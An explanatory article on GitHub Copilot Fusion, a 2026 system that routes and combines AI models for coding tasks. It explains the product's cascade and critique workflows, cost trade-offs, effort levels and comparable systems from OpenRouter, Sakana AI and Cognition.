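# GitHub Copilot Fusion and the 40% of pull requests started by AI agents

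## GitHub, pull requests and Copilot before October 2026

GitHub Copilot Fusion is a system that chooses which AI model, or combination of models, handles a programming task. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose website stores and tracks software code, released it on 28 October 2026. The same day, GitHub reported that AI agents had written the first drafts of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) opened on its site in September.

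GitHub is large enough that such a share matters well beyond one company. heise online's *GitHub* (2025) reported GitHub's own figures for October 2025: more than 180 million users, 630 million projects and 43 million merged pull requests a month. Around 82% of the code was in private projects, which outsiders cannot see.

### From a bug to a merged fix

A calendar program might have a bug that makes it reject 29 February 2028 as a date. The program's code is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. A programmer who wants to fix the bug normally makes a branch, a parallel version she can change without affecting the main one. Someone without permission to write to the repository can instead make a fork, a separate copy under their own account.

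She finds the faulty line, which sets February to 28 days every year, and corrects it. Then she saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of what she altered with a short description such as "Accept 29 February". The commit stays in the project's history, so a colleague can look up years later who changed that line and why. It exists only on her own computer until she sends it to GitHub with a push.

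The push puts her branch on GitHub, but the calendar that everyone else uses still has the bug. To add her fix to that calendar, she opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request has a description, a list of commits and a diff, which marks the lines she removed and added. If she wants to share unfinished work, she can open the pull request as a draft. Nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask the people responsible for the code she changed to review it.

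In many projects, opening a pull request also starts automated checks. A server builds the program and runs its tests, which are small pieces of code that run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. Suppose one test fails because her correction also accepts 29 February 2100, although 2100 is not a leap year. She pushes a second commit, and the pull request updates automatically.

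A colleague then reviews the pull request by reading the diff, commenting on particular lines, and either asking for changes or approving. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a box at the end of the page that lists anything that still blocks the merge, such as a missing approval or a failed check. Once nothing blocks it, someone merges the pull request, and the fix becomes part of the main version.

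Two features of this process matter for everything GitHub reported in October. First, a count of opened pull requests is a count of proposals, some of which are never merged. Second, review takes another person's time. An agent can write the leap-year fix in a few minutes, but a colleague still needs about as long as before to check it carefully.

### Completion, chat and agents

AI tools for programmers differ mainly in who takes the next step. With code completion, the programmer types, the tool suggests the next few words or lines, and she accepts or ignores them. With chat, she describes the leap-year bug, and a model explains it and perhaps writes a corrected function. She still has to put the function in the right file, run the tests and, if one fails, take the error message back to the chat.

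A coding agent does that work itself. Given the sentence "the calendar rejects 29 February", it searches the repository for the code that handles dates, edits the file, runs the tests, reads the failure about the year 2100, edits again and stops when the tests pass. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub tackles vibe coding chaos with a control center* (2025) describes such agents as completing programming tasks with minimal supervision. Agents working inside GitHub submit their changes as draft pull requests and comments, according to GitHub's *Pick your agent*, and people review them as they would a teammate's work.

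A language model cannot do any of this alone, since it only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. It gives the model the relevant files and a set of tools, such as a command for running tests. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, returns the result and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, is a harness, and so is Anthropic's Claude Code. A model can do better in one harness than in another, so a coding agent's benchmark score measures the model and harness together. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, therefore names both for Fusion's main rival in the tests, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5.

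The loop also makes agents much more expensive to run than the older tools. A completion takes one short call to a model, while an agent may make hundreds of calls over several hours. The agent also resends much of the same code and conversation with each call.

### Copilot becomes a platform for agents

GitHub released Copilot, its AI programming assistant, in 2021 as a code completion tool. It had little competition at first, but RedMonk's *GitHub in 2025* (2025), an industry analyst's account, describes a market in which each leading tool stayed ahead for about a year before the next overtook it, from ChatGPT in late 2022 to the code editors Cursor in 2023 and Windsurf in 2024. By the autumn of 2025 some customers were moving away from Copilot. One told TechTarget that their company had paused its use after seeing benchmark results for Claude Code, though GitHub's new announcements might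 bring it back.

Those announcements came at Universe, GitHub's yearly conference, on 28 October 2025. The main one was Agent HQ, a plan to let other companies' agents work directly on GitHub. GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) promised agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI "over the coming months", all under a customer's existing Copilot subscription. As a first step, subscribers to one of the more expensive plans could start using OpenAI's Codex that week in a test version of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Claude and Codex reached GitHub itself later, as public previews.

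The move made sense for a company losing ground to rival agents, because whichever agent a programmer preferred, its work would still end up as a pull request on GitHub. RedMonk's analyst saw nothing at the conference on the scale of the original Copilot, and thought the releases did more to improve the tools' basic abilities than to extend the most they could do.

Long agent sessions then led GitHub to change Copilot's pricing. Subscribers had been paying in "premium requests", and GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick chat question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, with the company absorbing much of the difference. On 1 June 2026 it switched to usage-based billing. Each plan now includes a monthly allowance of AI credits, and each model uses up credits at its own published rate per token (a fragment of text about the size of a short word).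 Agent sessions use credits, but completions do not. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) collected complaints from users as the change took effect, some of whom reported spending a month's allowance in less than a day. These anecdotes came from forums and social media, probably from heavy users, but they fit GitHub's account of which users it had been subsidising.

On 2 June, a day after the switch, GitHub (2026) presented the Copilot desktop app at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. The app is for people who run several agents at once. One agent might investigate a fault while another builds a feature and a third answers review comments, each in a separate copy of the code so that they do not overwrite one another's changes. Its Agent Merge function can follow a pull request through checks and reviews, fix failures, and merge it if the user has allowed that. The app was at first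 a technical preview for existing paying subscribers. From 6 July, GitHub (2026) offered it on every plan, including the free one.

By the summer of 2026, an agent could take part in every stage of the leap-year fix, from finding the line to merging the change. GitHub acknowledged at the June launch that more pull requests from agents put more pressure on review, and it responded by extending Copilot's automated code review.

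### Why choosing a model became a burden

Copilot users choose a model from a menu called the model picker, and the list was growing and changing quickly. In the first week of September 2026, GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Later that month came GPT-6.1 Sol, which GitHub (2026) recommended for agentic coding and terminal work, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it recommended for well-defined everyday jobs such as fixing bugs. GitHub also retires models, and it scheduled another batch for withdrawal on 19 October. Developers who had worked out in July which model suited which job had to do so again in the autumn.

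Even a developer who keeps up has to guess which model to use, because it is often unclear how hard a task is until someone has tried it. The leap-year bug may be one wrong line, or the same mistake may be repeated in a dozen files. Under usage-based billing, the customer pays for a wrong guess. A weak model may fail, which adds the price of a second attempt with a stronger one, and using the strongest model every time means paying top rates for trivial edits.

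Switching models in the middle of a long session also adds cost. Model providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they keep the intermediate results in a cache. One model generally cannot use another's cache, so the new model has to process the whole conversation again at the full rate.

Habit may matter as much as any of this. GitHub's (2026) launch notice for Fusion quotes an AT&T engineer who says that developers would choose a powerful model for a complex task and then forget to switch back. This is a customer testimonial without numbers, but the behaviour is plausible.

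GitHub's first remedy was a menu entry named Auto, which appeared as a preview in September 2025. According to GitHub's *Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview* (2025), Auto chose among five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, based on availability. The developer's task had little effect on the choice. Choosing by availability helped users avoid hitting their rate limits, the caps on how much they can use a model in a given period, and helped GitHub spread its load. Auto became generally available in VS Code on 10 December 2025 and still chose by availability, though GitHub (2025) said it would soon match the model to the complexity of the request.

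Task-based routing came to Auto in VS Code on 20 May 2026. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) describes how Auto chooses a model. It first considers which models are available and working reliably, then rates the task on several dimensions, including the reasoning it needs, the complexity of the code to write and the difficulty of diagnosing the bug. It also tries to switch models only when little cached text would be wasted. Paying subscribers got a 10% discount for using Auto. Under the billing rules of the time, it could choose only from models that cost one premium request or less, which excluded the most expensive ones. On 17 June, Auto became available in Copilot's chat on the web and on phones.

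Auto still gave each request to a single model. Some developers were already combining models by hand, asking one to write the code and another to criticise it, or taking a problem to a stronger model when a cheaper one couldn't solve it. On 4 September 2026 GitHub released a research preview that automated this practice. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes it as a system that builds a plan for each task and can use models from several providers to carry it out. The preview appeared as an option in the model picker, and GitHub advised people to try it on substantial tasks that fit in a single prompt, because it still needed work on long back-and-forth sessions.

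### The announcements of 28 October 2026

Eight weeks later, at Universe 2026, GitHub merged HydraFusion and Auto into one product, Copilot Fusion, and made it available on all Copilot plans. *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026), the company's announcement, covered it alongside other releases. Business customers on GitHub's Enterprise plan also gained access to every Copilot feature without a separate subscription. GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its yearly report on activity across the platform, the same day. News coverage combined the two stories, as in the headline *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* (Constantin, 2026), but they are separate claims. The 40% figure covers pull requests opened in September, before Copilot Fusion was on sale and while its predecessor was a weeks-old research preview, so Fusion can hardly have caused it. The figure also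 doesn't measure how well Fusion chooses models.

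## How Copilot Fusion chooses and combines models

Copilot Fusion appears in Copilot's model picker alongside models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but it is software that runs each time a developer submits a prompt, chooses which models should work on it, and passes their output from one to the next. "It's not a model. It's an orchestration engine at runtime," Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Franzen.

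Copilot Fusion combines two functions that GitHub used to offer under separate names. Auto handled routing, which means choosing one model for a request. HydraFusion added orchestration, which means coordinating several model calls with different roles within one task.

Routing had been in use much longer when GitHub merged the two. Auto handled more than 9 billion requests in June 2026, IT Brief UK reported, and more than half of Copilot's paying users let GitHub pick the model.

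GitHub described the September preview in more depth than the October release, and some details changed in between. The main sources for the release are GitHub's launch notice, which includes a diagram of the workflows, and GitHub's documentation. Thornton (2026), a cloud engineer who uses Fusion daily, summarises the documentation in *GitHub Copilot Fusion*.

### From the prompt to the change set

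When a developer selects Copilot Fusion and enters a request, the system first has to estimate what the task demands. In the preview, GitHub used what it calls capability signals, which cover reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. Fixing a calendar that rejects 29 February, for example, needs some debugging and very little new code, while rebuilding the calendar around time zones would need much more reasoning.

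These are nearly the same dimensions that GitHub listed for Auto in May, so HydraFusion probably grew out of Auto's router. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* adds that Auto chooses based on what the user wants done, not the language of the request, so a bug report should go to the same model whether it is written in English or Japanese.

It is unclear how the system computes the signals. In the launch notice, GitHub credits Auto with "fine-tuned model selection", and in the September post it thanks colleagues who curated training data and built a training pipeline. At least part of the router is therefore probably a trained model, but GitHub does not disclose its size or training data in either place.

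HydraFusion then looked for the simplest workflow that it predicted would meet the needs of the request, adding model calls only where they were likely to improve the result. GitHub describes this as an optimisation problem of finding the most efficient way to reach a required level of quality. It doesn't state that level or explain how it weighs cost against waiting time. For the leap-year bug, a single inexpensive model would be a sensible choice.

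The chosen model then goes through the usual agent loop. If the workflow includes a second model, the system passes it the draft at the right moment. Thornton says developers can follow each step in the Copilot app, then hover over the effort label under a response to see which models took part.

The preview returned one answer and one set of code edits, however many models contributed. She doesn't have to choose between two competing fixes for February. The edits stay within the permissions she has given Copilot.

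When a developer types a follow-up, the released product chooses a workflow again, so a session can move from one model working alone to a reviewed draft and back. But it tries to keep the same model for the main conversation so that it can reuse the cached text. GitHub had already found with Auto that switching models mid-session raised costs without improving quality much. The opening prompt may therefore affect the whole session. If a session starts with a trivial question and moves on to a hard feature, Fusion may keep the model it first chose and use others only as helpers.

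### Single and Cascade

In the Single workflow, one model does the whole job. It can use tools and edit files, and no other model reviews the result. This is ordinary routing, and it remains common even where Fusion could do more. In a screenshot that GitHub (2026) published on 17 November, Fusion is set to its middle effort level and gives a request for a New York weather app to a single model.

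In Cascade, a cheaper model, which GitHub's launch diagram labels the primary model, first makes a complete attempt at the task. A second model, the judge, then reviews the attempt. If the judge accepts it, the developer gets the cheaper model's work. Otherwise, the judge escalates the task to a stronger model.

The judge decides only whether the draft is good enough, and does not improve it. GitHub does not make clear what the judge bases that decision on, which is one of the larger gaps in its account. A judge given the test results has much better evidence than one given only the changed lines. In the preview, GitHub ran review steps without tools. If that included the judge, it could not run tests and had to rely on whatever the first model had run.

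When a task is escalated, the stronger model starts over. GitHub describes its output as a "fresh-start answer", although the launch diagram labels the model a "repair model". Starting over makes sense because, if the cheap model misunderstood the bug, a stronger model that continued from its draft might repeat the misunderstanding. However, the customer pays for the draft and gets nothing from it. The diagram doesn't show whether the stronger model can see the failed attempt or the judge's reasons for rejecting it, or what happens to files that the first model has already changed. It also shows no second check, so the stronger model's answer seems to go straight to the developer.

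### What a cascade costs

GitHub's posts don't include prices or error rates for each step of a cascade, so these numbers are invented. A draft from the cheap model costs $1.50, the judge's check costs $0.30, and an attempt by the strong model costs $6.00. The cheap model gets 60% of tasks right. The judge passes 95% of correct drafts and 20% of incorrect ones.

In an example with 100 tasks, 60 drafts are right and 40 are wrong. The judge accepts 57 of the right drafts and 8 of the wrong ones, so the other 35 tasks go to the strong model. Drafting and checking cost $1.80 per task, and the strong model adds $6.00 for each task it receives. The average cost per task is $1.80 + 0.35 × $6.00 = $3.90, about a third less than sending everything to the strong model. However, 8% of all tasks end with a wrong answer that the judge has approved.

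In general, with D for the draft, K for the check, S for the strong model and A for the share of drafts that the judge accepts:

mean cost = D + K + (1 − A) × S

The cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone when this is less than S, or equivalently when A is greater than (D + K) / S. Here that threshold is $1.80 / $6.00, or 30%. If the judge accepts fewer than 30% of drafts, using the strong model alone is cheaper.

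The acceptance rate depends on how hard the tasks are for the cheap model. With the same prices and the same judge:

| Drafts that are right | Drafts the judge accepts | Mean cost per task | Tasks ending in an accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $3.00 | 4% |
| 60% | 65% | $3.90 | 8% |
| 30% | 42.5% | $5.25 | 14% |
| 10% | 27.5% | $6.15 | 18% |

The third row shows that quality becomes a problem well before cost does. The cascade still saves 75 cents a task there, but about a third of the drafts that the judge accepts are wrong.

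A judge that accepts too many wrong drafts also makes a cascade look cheaper than it should. In the earlier case where 60% of drafts are right, if the judge passes half of the wrong drafts instead of a fifth, fewer tasks reach the strong model and the mean cost falls from $3.90 to $3.18. But the share of tasks with an accepted wrong answer rises from 8% to 20%. A low cost per task is no evidence that a cascade works unless somebody independent of the judge has also checked the answers.

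The cascade compares better with the strong model alone because the strong model makes mistakes too. Accepting a wrong draft loses a task only if the strong model would have solved it, and some of the accepted right drafts will be for tasks the strong model would have failed. Suppose it would have solved 4 of the 8 tasks with accepted wrong drafts and failed 3 of the 57 with accepted right ones. Then the cascade solves one task in a hundred fewer than the strong model alone, at 65% of the price. With slightly different numbers, the cascade would solve more tasks, so a combination of models can beat its strongest member.

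The approach does less well on time, because a developer whose task escalates waits for the draft, then the check, and then the strong model she could have started with. The router is supposed to prevent this by recognising tasks like those in the last row and sending them straight to the strong model. Its estimate of difficulty affects the final bill as much as the judge does.

### Critique

In Critique, one model drafts a solution, another comments on it, and the first revises it. A cascade would discard a flawed draft instead of correcting it. A comment is enough if the calendar fix is nearly right and fails only for the year 2100, but a fresh start may be better if the model has edited the wrong file. GitHub says it intended Critique for tasks where a review is more useful than another unaided attempt.

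In the September preview, the critic always came from a different model family than the drafter. A family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models. GitHub had already used the same arrangement in Rubber Duck, a review feature of Copilot CLI. GitHub wanted an independent perspective, which a model from the same family might not provide because models with similar training data and methods probably make some of the same mistakes.

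How much this matters depends on how often the drafter and critic make the same mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 drafts contain an error and that the drafter fixes every error the critic reports. A critic that misses 30% of errors leaves 6 bad drafts, while one that shares most of the drafter's blind spots, and so misses 80%, leaves 16 for about the same price. Both figures are too low because they leave out cases in which the critic objects to correct code and the drafter then breaks it.

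The preview's critic also had no tools. It worked in a separate context, with its own input rather than the drafter's running session, and it could not change the repository. GitHub designed it this way so that a model could assess the work independently without altering it. Because only one model writes, nobody has to merge two sets of edits, and a critic that reads a draft and replies once should also cost far less than one that runs its own agent loop. But a critic without tools can reason only about the material it receives, so it can't run the tests or search the repository for a second function with the same mistake about February. After the review, the drafting model revised once, and the workflow ended.

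GitHub seems to have loosened this design for the released product. The critic is still read-only, and according to the launch diagram it can either approve the draft or send it back for revision, so an approved draft doesn't need a third call. The launch notice mentions one reviewing model. Thornton, working from the documentation, describes several critics that review the draft independently and an original model that revises it using their combined feedback. Neither account includes the rule about different families or the limit of one revision. Both may still apply, but they are established only for the preview.

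Critique can also save money. Rodriguez described it to Franzen as a way to use a more capable model for review without assigning the most expensive model to every stage. Drafting takes longest because the model makes many calls to read files, edit and run tests. A cheaper model can draft while a stronger one reviews the result. In a cascade, by contrast, the stronger model takes over the writing when the cheaper one fails, and does no reviewing.

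Thornton likes having a second model challenge a change that rests on a doubtful assumption, but he still wants the project's own checks to pass. When two models agree on a Terraform change (Terraform sets up cloud servers from written instructions), he learns very little about whether it will do what he expects. Similarly, if two models treat 2100 as a leap year, a test that contradicts them is better evidence than their agreement.

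### Keeping several models under control

More model calls mean more things that can go wrong. A critic model may hang, a provider may go offline mid-task, or the developer may cancel while a strong model is rewriting much of the project. In September, GitHub listed five operating principles for HydraFusion that deal with such cases.

Before anything runs, validated routing checks that the workflow is well defined, that each role has an available model, and that the system has a fallback if a model fails. Bounded execution gives every call a time limit and a defined way to stop, so a stuck model can't keep running up costs. Isolated review means that critics can't use tools. The models that solve the task work in the shared workspace, subject to Copilot's normal permission checks.

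The principle most visible to a developer is fail-safe application, which means that Copilot applies no patch if she cancels the workflow or it fails validation. Her calendar program stays as it was, rather than gaining a new date function that the rest of the program doesn't call yet.

Complete accounting, the last of the five, requires the system to add up the cost of every step, including retries and fallbacks. Without it, price comparisons would be misleading. In the invented cascade above, someone who counted only the model that produced the final answer would record $1.50 for 65% of tasks and $6.00 for the rest, for a mean of about $3.08 instead of $3.90. The runtime also records each step's role, outcome, cost and delay so engineers can find out why a task went wrong.

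GitHub set out these principles for the preview and did not repeat them in its launch notice for Fusion. It has not made public how strictly the released version follows them, though it would have little reason to drop them from a product it now sells on every plan.

### How GitHub built the routing policy

A routing policy is the set of rules that turns capability signals into a workflow. For example, a task that needs a lot of debugging and little reasoning might go to a cascade that starts with model X and escalates to model Y. GitHub used an automatic method called beam search instead of having engineers write the rules and adjust the thresholds by hand.

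As an invented example, suppose the system sorts each of the four signals into low, medium or high, which gives 81 types of task. If a policy can assign any of ten workflows to each type, there are 10^81 possible policies, too many to test. Beam search builds a policy one task type at a time and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. With a beam of five, it tries all ten workflows for the first type and keeps the best five partial policies. It extends each of those with all ten workflows for the second type, which makes fifty candidates, and again keeps the best five. After all 81 types, it has scored about 4,000 candidates.

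Beam search can discard a partial policy that looks poor early on but would have led to the best complete one. GitHub writes that it used beam search to build the "optimal" policy, but the method finds a good policy for the tasks used in the search and generally can't guarantee the best one.

GitHub scored each candidate on quality, cost and types of failure against the same frozen baseline, so that a gain reflected the new policy and not a change in the baseline. It drew the tasks from two public benchmarks and from CheckpointBench, an internal set built from real Copilot coding sessions. Each session is tied to a fixed version of a public repository, so engineers can replay it. Two faults in the test software spoiled some runs in August. GitHub excluded those runs and fixed the faults.

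Tuning on real sessions should help the policy fit what Copilot users ask for. However, GitHub repeatedly refined HydraFusion on the three benchmarks it then used to report its results, which can unintentionally fit a policy to those particular test tasks. GitHub tuned on three benchmarks partly to avoid fitting any single one, and presented the preview as a way to see how the results carried over to ordinary work.

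In its launch notice, GitHub says it has improved performance since the preview but doesn't explain how. The models have also changed, so Fusion's current policy presumably differs from the one in August.

### Standard, High and Max

Developers control Copilot Fusion mainly by choosing one of three effort levels. According to GitHub's launch notice, Standard favours versatile models for everyday coding, High favours capable models for harder problems, and Max favours the most capable models. Taken alone, this description suggests that the levels differ only in the strength of their models.

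According to Thornton's summary of the documentation, Standard selects one model for each task, and only High and Max may orchestrate the much-advertised combination of models. A developer who leaves Fusion on Standard therefore gets a router, the successor to Auto, and no second model checks the work.

GitHub's instructions for users of the earlier versions fit this reading. Anyone who had enabled Auto, HydraFusion or HydraFusion Max moved automatically to the "corresponding" level of Fusion. GitHub doesn't list the pairs, but the natural match is Auto with Standard, HydraFusion with High, and HydraFusion Max with Max.

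High and Max allow extra calls but don't require them, as the New York weather app shows. Thornton says Max prioritizes the deepest reasoning but still takes token use into account. It is less clear whether a higher level also makes each model reason for longer. Many models have their own setting for how much they reason before answering, and GitHub ran all of them at medium in its September tests. Rodriguez calls Fusion's levels "reasoning efforts", which suggests that Max might raise that setting, but the launch notice describes only the preferred models at each level.

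The right level depends more on what could go wrong than on the size of the change. In Thornton's example, a change of a few lines to login code may deserve more scrutiny than a mechanical edit across dozens of files. The leap-year fix would be a Standard task for a hobby calendar but might justify High for a hospital's appointment system.

### Which models, and where

GitHub's launch notice doesn't identify the models in Fusion's pool, and names a model only when describing a rival configuration in a benchmark comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, published a partial list the same day. Its *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol among the models that Fusion can choose.

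On 17 November GitHub added one model to each level: Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Max, GPT-6.1 Terra to High, and Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to Standard. Sonnet 5.5 had already been listed in the pool on 28 October, which is consistent with the later announcement if it was at first available only at a lower level. The November announcement shows that each level has its own pool, which the launch notice had only implied.

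GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also arrived in Copilot on 17 November, but GitHub did not list them among Fusion's new models. A developer who wants the newest model on its first day may still have to pick it by hand. Testing may explain a delay, since GitHub says it evaluates new models before adding them to the pool, and a new model can disrupt a policy tuned for the old ones. Each addition may also change how Fusion handles a familiar task, even if the developer hasn't changed any settings.

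Neither the launch notice nor the November update gives a complete list of the models in the pool by level, or identifies which ones serve as judges and critics. Under Auto, GitHub could send individual subscribers' requests to models it was still evaluating, unless the subscribers opted out. Neither announcement specifies whether Fusion does the same. In September, GitHub described HydraFusion as part of a plan to route work between cloud models, combinations of models, and local models that run on the user's computer. So far, GitHub has not described any of the models it has named for Fusion as local.

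The Fusion preview began in Copilot CLI and came to VS Code and the Copilot app on 30 September. Early testers asked for wider availability more than for anything else, according to GitHub (2026). Fusion launched on 28 October in those three tools and the JetBrains code editors. The November update added GitHub's website, Visual Studio (a larger Microsoft development program, separate from VS Code) and test versions of GitHub's iPhone and Android apps, with the regular versions to follow. Auto had also worked in Eclipse and in Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone and Mac apps, but neither was on GitHub's lists for Fusion by 17 November.

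## Other systems that combine models

GitHub was the third company in five months to release a product called Fusion. OpenRouter and Cognition both used the name in June 2026, the same month that Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, published its report on a related system called Fugu. All four systems look like one model to the user, but several models may work on a request. The systems differ in what those models do.

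The basic ideas date from when language models mostly answered single questions. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced an early cascade that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. *RouteLLM* (Ong and colleagues, 2024) used people's preferences between chatbot answers to train a router that chose between a strong and a weak model. The router more than halved costs in some tests with little loss of quality. Routing is harder for coding agents because the difficulty of the work can change during a session.

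### OpenRouter's panel

OpenRouter runs a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Thomas's launch post of 12 June, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, describes how OpenRouter's Fusion works. A panel of models answers the prompt in parallel, each with web search. A judge model then reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only one includes and what they may all have missed. Finally, the model the developer called writes an answer based on that analysis.

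With a panel of three, one question takes at least five model calls, and more when the panel searches the web. The user waits for the slowest model on the panel and then for the two later stages. Thomas says the total wait is often two to three times as long as for a standard call.

None of Copilot Fusion's three workflows, by contrast, has a model merge rival solutions. Merging suits research reports because a good paragraph from one answer usually fits beside a good paragraph from another, but two patches that fix the same bug in different functions may break the program when combined. OpenRouter suggests using Fusion alongside a coding model rather than in place of one. The coding model would do the routine work and call Fusion as a tool for the occasional big question, such as how to structure a program. In a conference panel transcript, AI Engineer's *The State of Model Routing* (2026),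 OpenRouter's speaker conceded that Fusion was "not super well optimized for coding".

### Sakana's trained coordinators

Sakana AI trained language models to coordinate other models. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) covers two of these coordinators, which drew on a pool that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The faster one, Fugu, picks one model for each turn of the agent loop by scoring every model in the pool based on the conversation so far. It writes no text itself, so choosing adds little delay, and each turn still needs only one call to a large model. Fugu can switch models during a task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus, using Opus at critical points in the debugging.

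To train Fugu, Sakana ran every model in the pool several times on each of many problems with known answers. It then turned the models' average success rates on a problem, r, into target probabilities for choosing them:

p(j) = exp(r(j)/τ) / Σ exp(r(k)/τ)

The sum runs over all models k in the pool, and a smaller τ favours the best model more strongly. For example, with invented success rates of 90%, 80% and 20% and τ = 0.2, the targets are 61%, 37% and 2%. These targets are more informative than a label that names only the best model, because they also show that the second model is nearly as good.

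Sakana then refined Fugu with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different versions of the coordinator and blends the most successful ones. The tasks for this stage came from real sessions in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. Single questions would not have shown that some models plan well but are unreliable at editing files and using tools.

Fugu-Ultra, the slower coordinator, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction, a model to carry it out and the earlier results that model may see. The models otherwise work in isolation within a plan. Sakana AI argues that without this separation, the first model to touch the files sets the direction and the others follow. In training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't parse it, half a point if it ran but produced a wrong answer, and one point if the answer was right.

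One request to Fugu-Ultra can therefore take a planning call and five agent runs, each with as many tool calls as it needs. DeepLearning.AI's *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* gives an all-inclusive price for Fugu-Ultra of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Both rates double for very long contexts. Fugu costs the standard rate of the top model it uses.

### Cognition's sidekick

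ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026) summarises Devin Fusion, a system from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Devin Fusion runs two agents throughout a session. A frontier model, one of the strongest available, plans the work, interprets unclear requirements and reviews the result, while reading as little as possible. A cheaper model, the "sidekick", does most of the rest, such as exploring the code, making routine edits and running tests.

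The frontier model's review resembles Copilot's Critique workflow when a cheap model writes the draft, but in Devin the stronger model is in charge from the start. Cognition also has a plain router, Adaptive, which is similar to Copilot's Auto. Cognition recommends Fusion over Adaptive for most users.

Much of the design is about caching. In an earlier Cognition tool, one model could query another for advice, but each query resent the whole context at full price. The sidekick keeps its own running conversation, so it can reread earlier material from its cache for about a tenth of the price. In long sessions, the harness must eventually replace the conversation with a summary. This makes the cache useless anyway, so Devin switches models then if the task has become harder or easier.

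The sidekick may fail to detect that a task is too hard for it. At the conference, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan described a cheap way to check. Caches typically expire after about five minutes unless they are used, so Devin has to refresh the frontier model's cache regularly. It can use the same call to ask the frontier model whether the sidekick is pursuing an unproductive approach.

The number of calls depends on how the frontier model divides the job. Devin can cost less than the frontier model alone because its two agents mostly do different work, whereas OpenRouter's panel does the same work several times. When the task was to modernise JavaScript code and check it with a slow test suite, delegation cut the cost by 62% without hurting quality. On a complicated web feature that needed subtle judgement, delegation saved money but made the code worse. ZenML points out that Cognition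 reports mainly on cost and scores and says little about waiting time.

### Why a group might beat its best member

A cheaper helper model can save money. More surprisingly, a combination of models may solve tasks that its strongest member can't. This is worthwhile only if the models make different mistakes, a judge can tell good work from bad, and the improvement justifies the extra calls.

The first two conditions depend on each other. In a hypothetical example, two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and their failures are independent. Both solve 36 tasks, only one solves 48, and neither solves 16. A judge that picks the right answer in 80% of those 48 brings the pair's total to about 74, while a judge that guesses brings it to 60, the same as either model alone. If the models mostly fail on the same tasks, so that both solve 50 and only one solves 20, the 80% judge brings the total to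 66.

The judge needs to be more accurate when one model is weaker. If one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and the other solves 40, again with independent failures, there are 54 tasks that only one of them solves, and the stronger model is right on 42 of those. Always choosing the stronger model is therefore correct on 78% of the 54 tasks. A judge that is right less often than that produces a worse result than the stronger model alone.

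A model that merges answers can sometimes beat these limits by combining the correct parts of two wrong answers. Sakana gives an example about a position in the computer game *Heroes of Might & Magic III*, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions. Gemini got a defence value wrong and GPT misapplied a rule. A second Gemini call was given both attempts, kept the correct part of each and reached the right answer.

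### Different models or more attempts

OpenRouter tested its Fusion on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, each graded against about 39 criteria. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

| Panel | Fused score | Best member alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 65.3% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 60.0% | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | 60.0% | 7.6 |
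| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% | 58.8% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 60.3% | 4.4 |

Every panel beat its best member, but Opus paired with itself also beat a single Opus, by 6.7 points. Replacing the second Opus with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 points more, so about three quarters of that pair's advantage over a single Opus seems to come from trying twice and merging. The 2.1 points may not all be due to diversity, since GPT-5.5 alone also scored slightly higher than Opus alone.

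The headline pair, Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, has no similar control using two runs of Fable. If Fable gained as much from a second attempt as Opus did, two runs would score about 72%, more than the pair. It might well gain less, since it starts from a higher score. Fable's content filters also blocked seven tasks, so its results cover only 93.

The test also limited models to a fixed number of tool calls, and Thomas suspects that Opus alone would have scored higher with more. A panel of two models presumably got twice as many. If so, some of the gain comes from doing more research, and a fairer comparison would be with a single model allowed twice as many calls.

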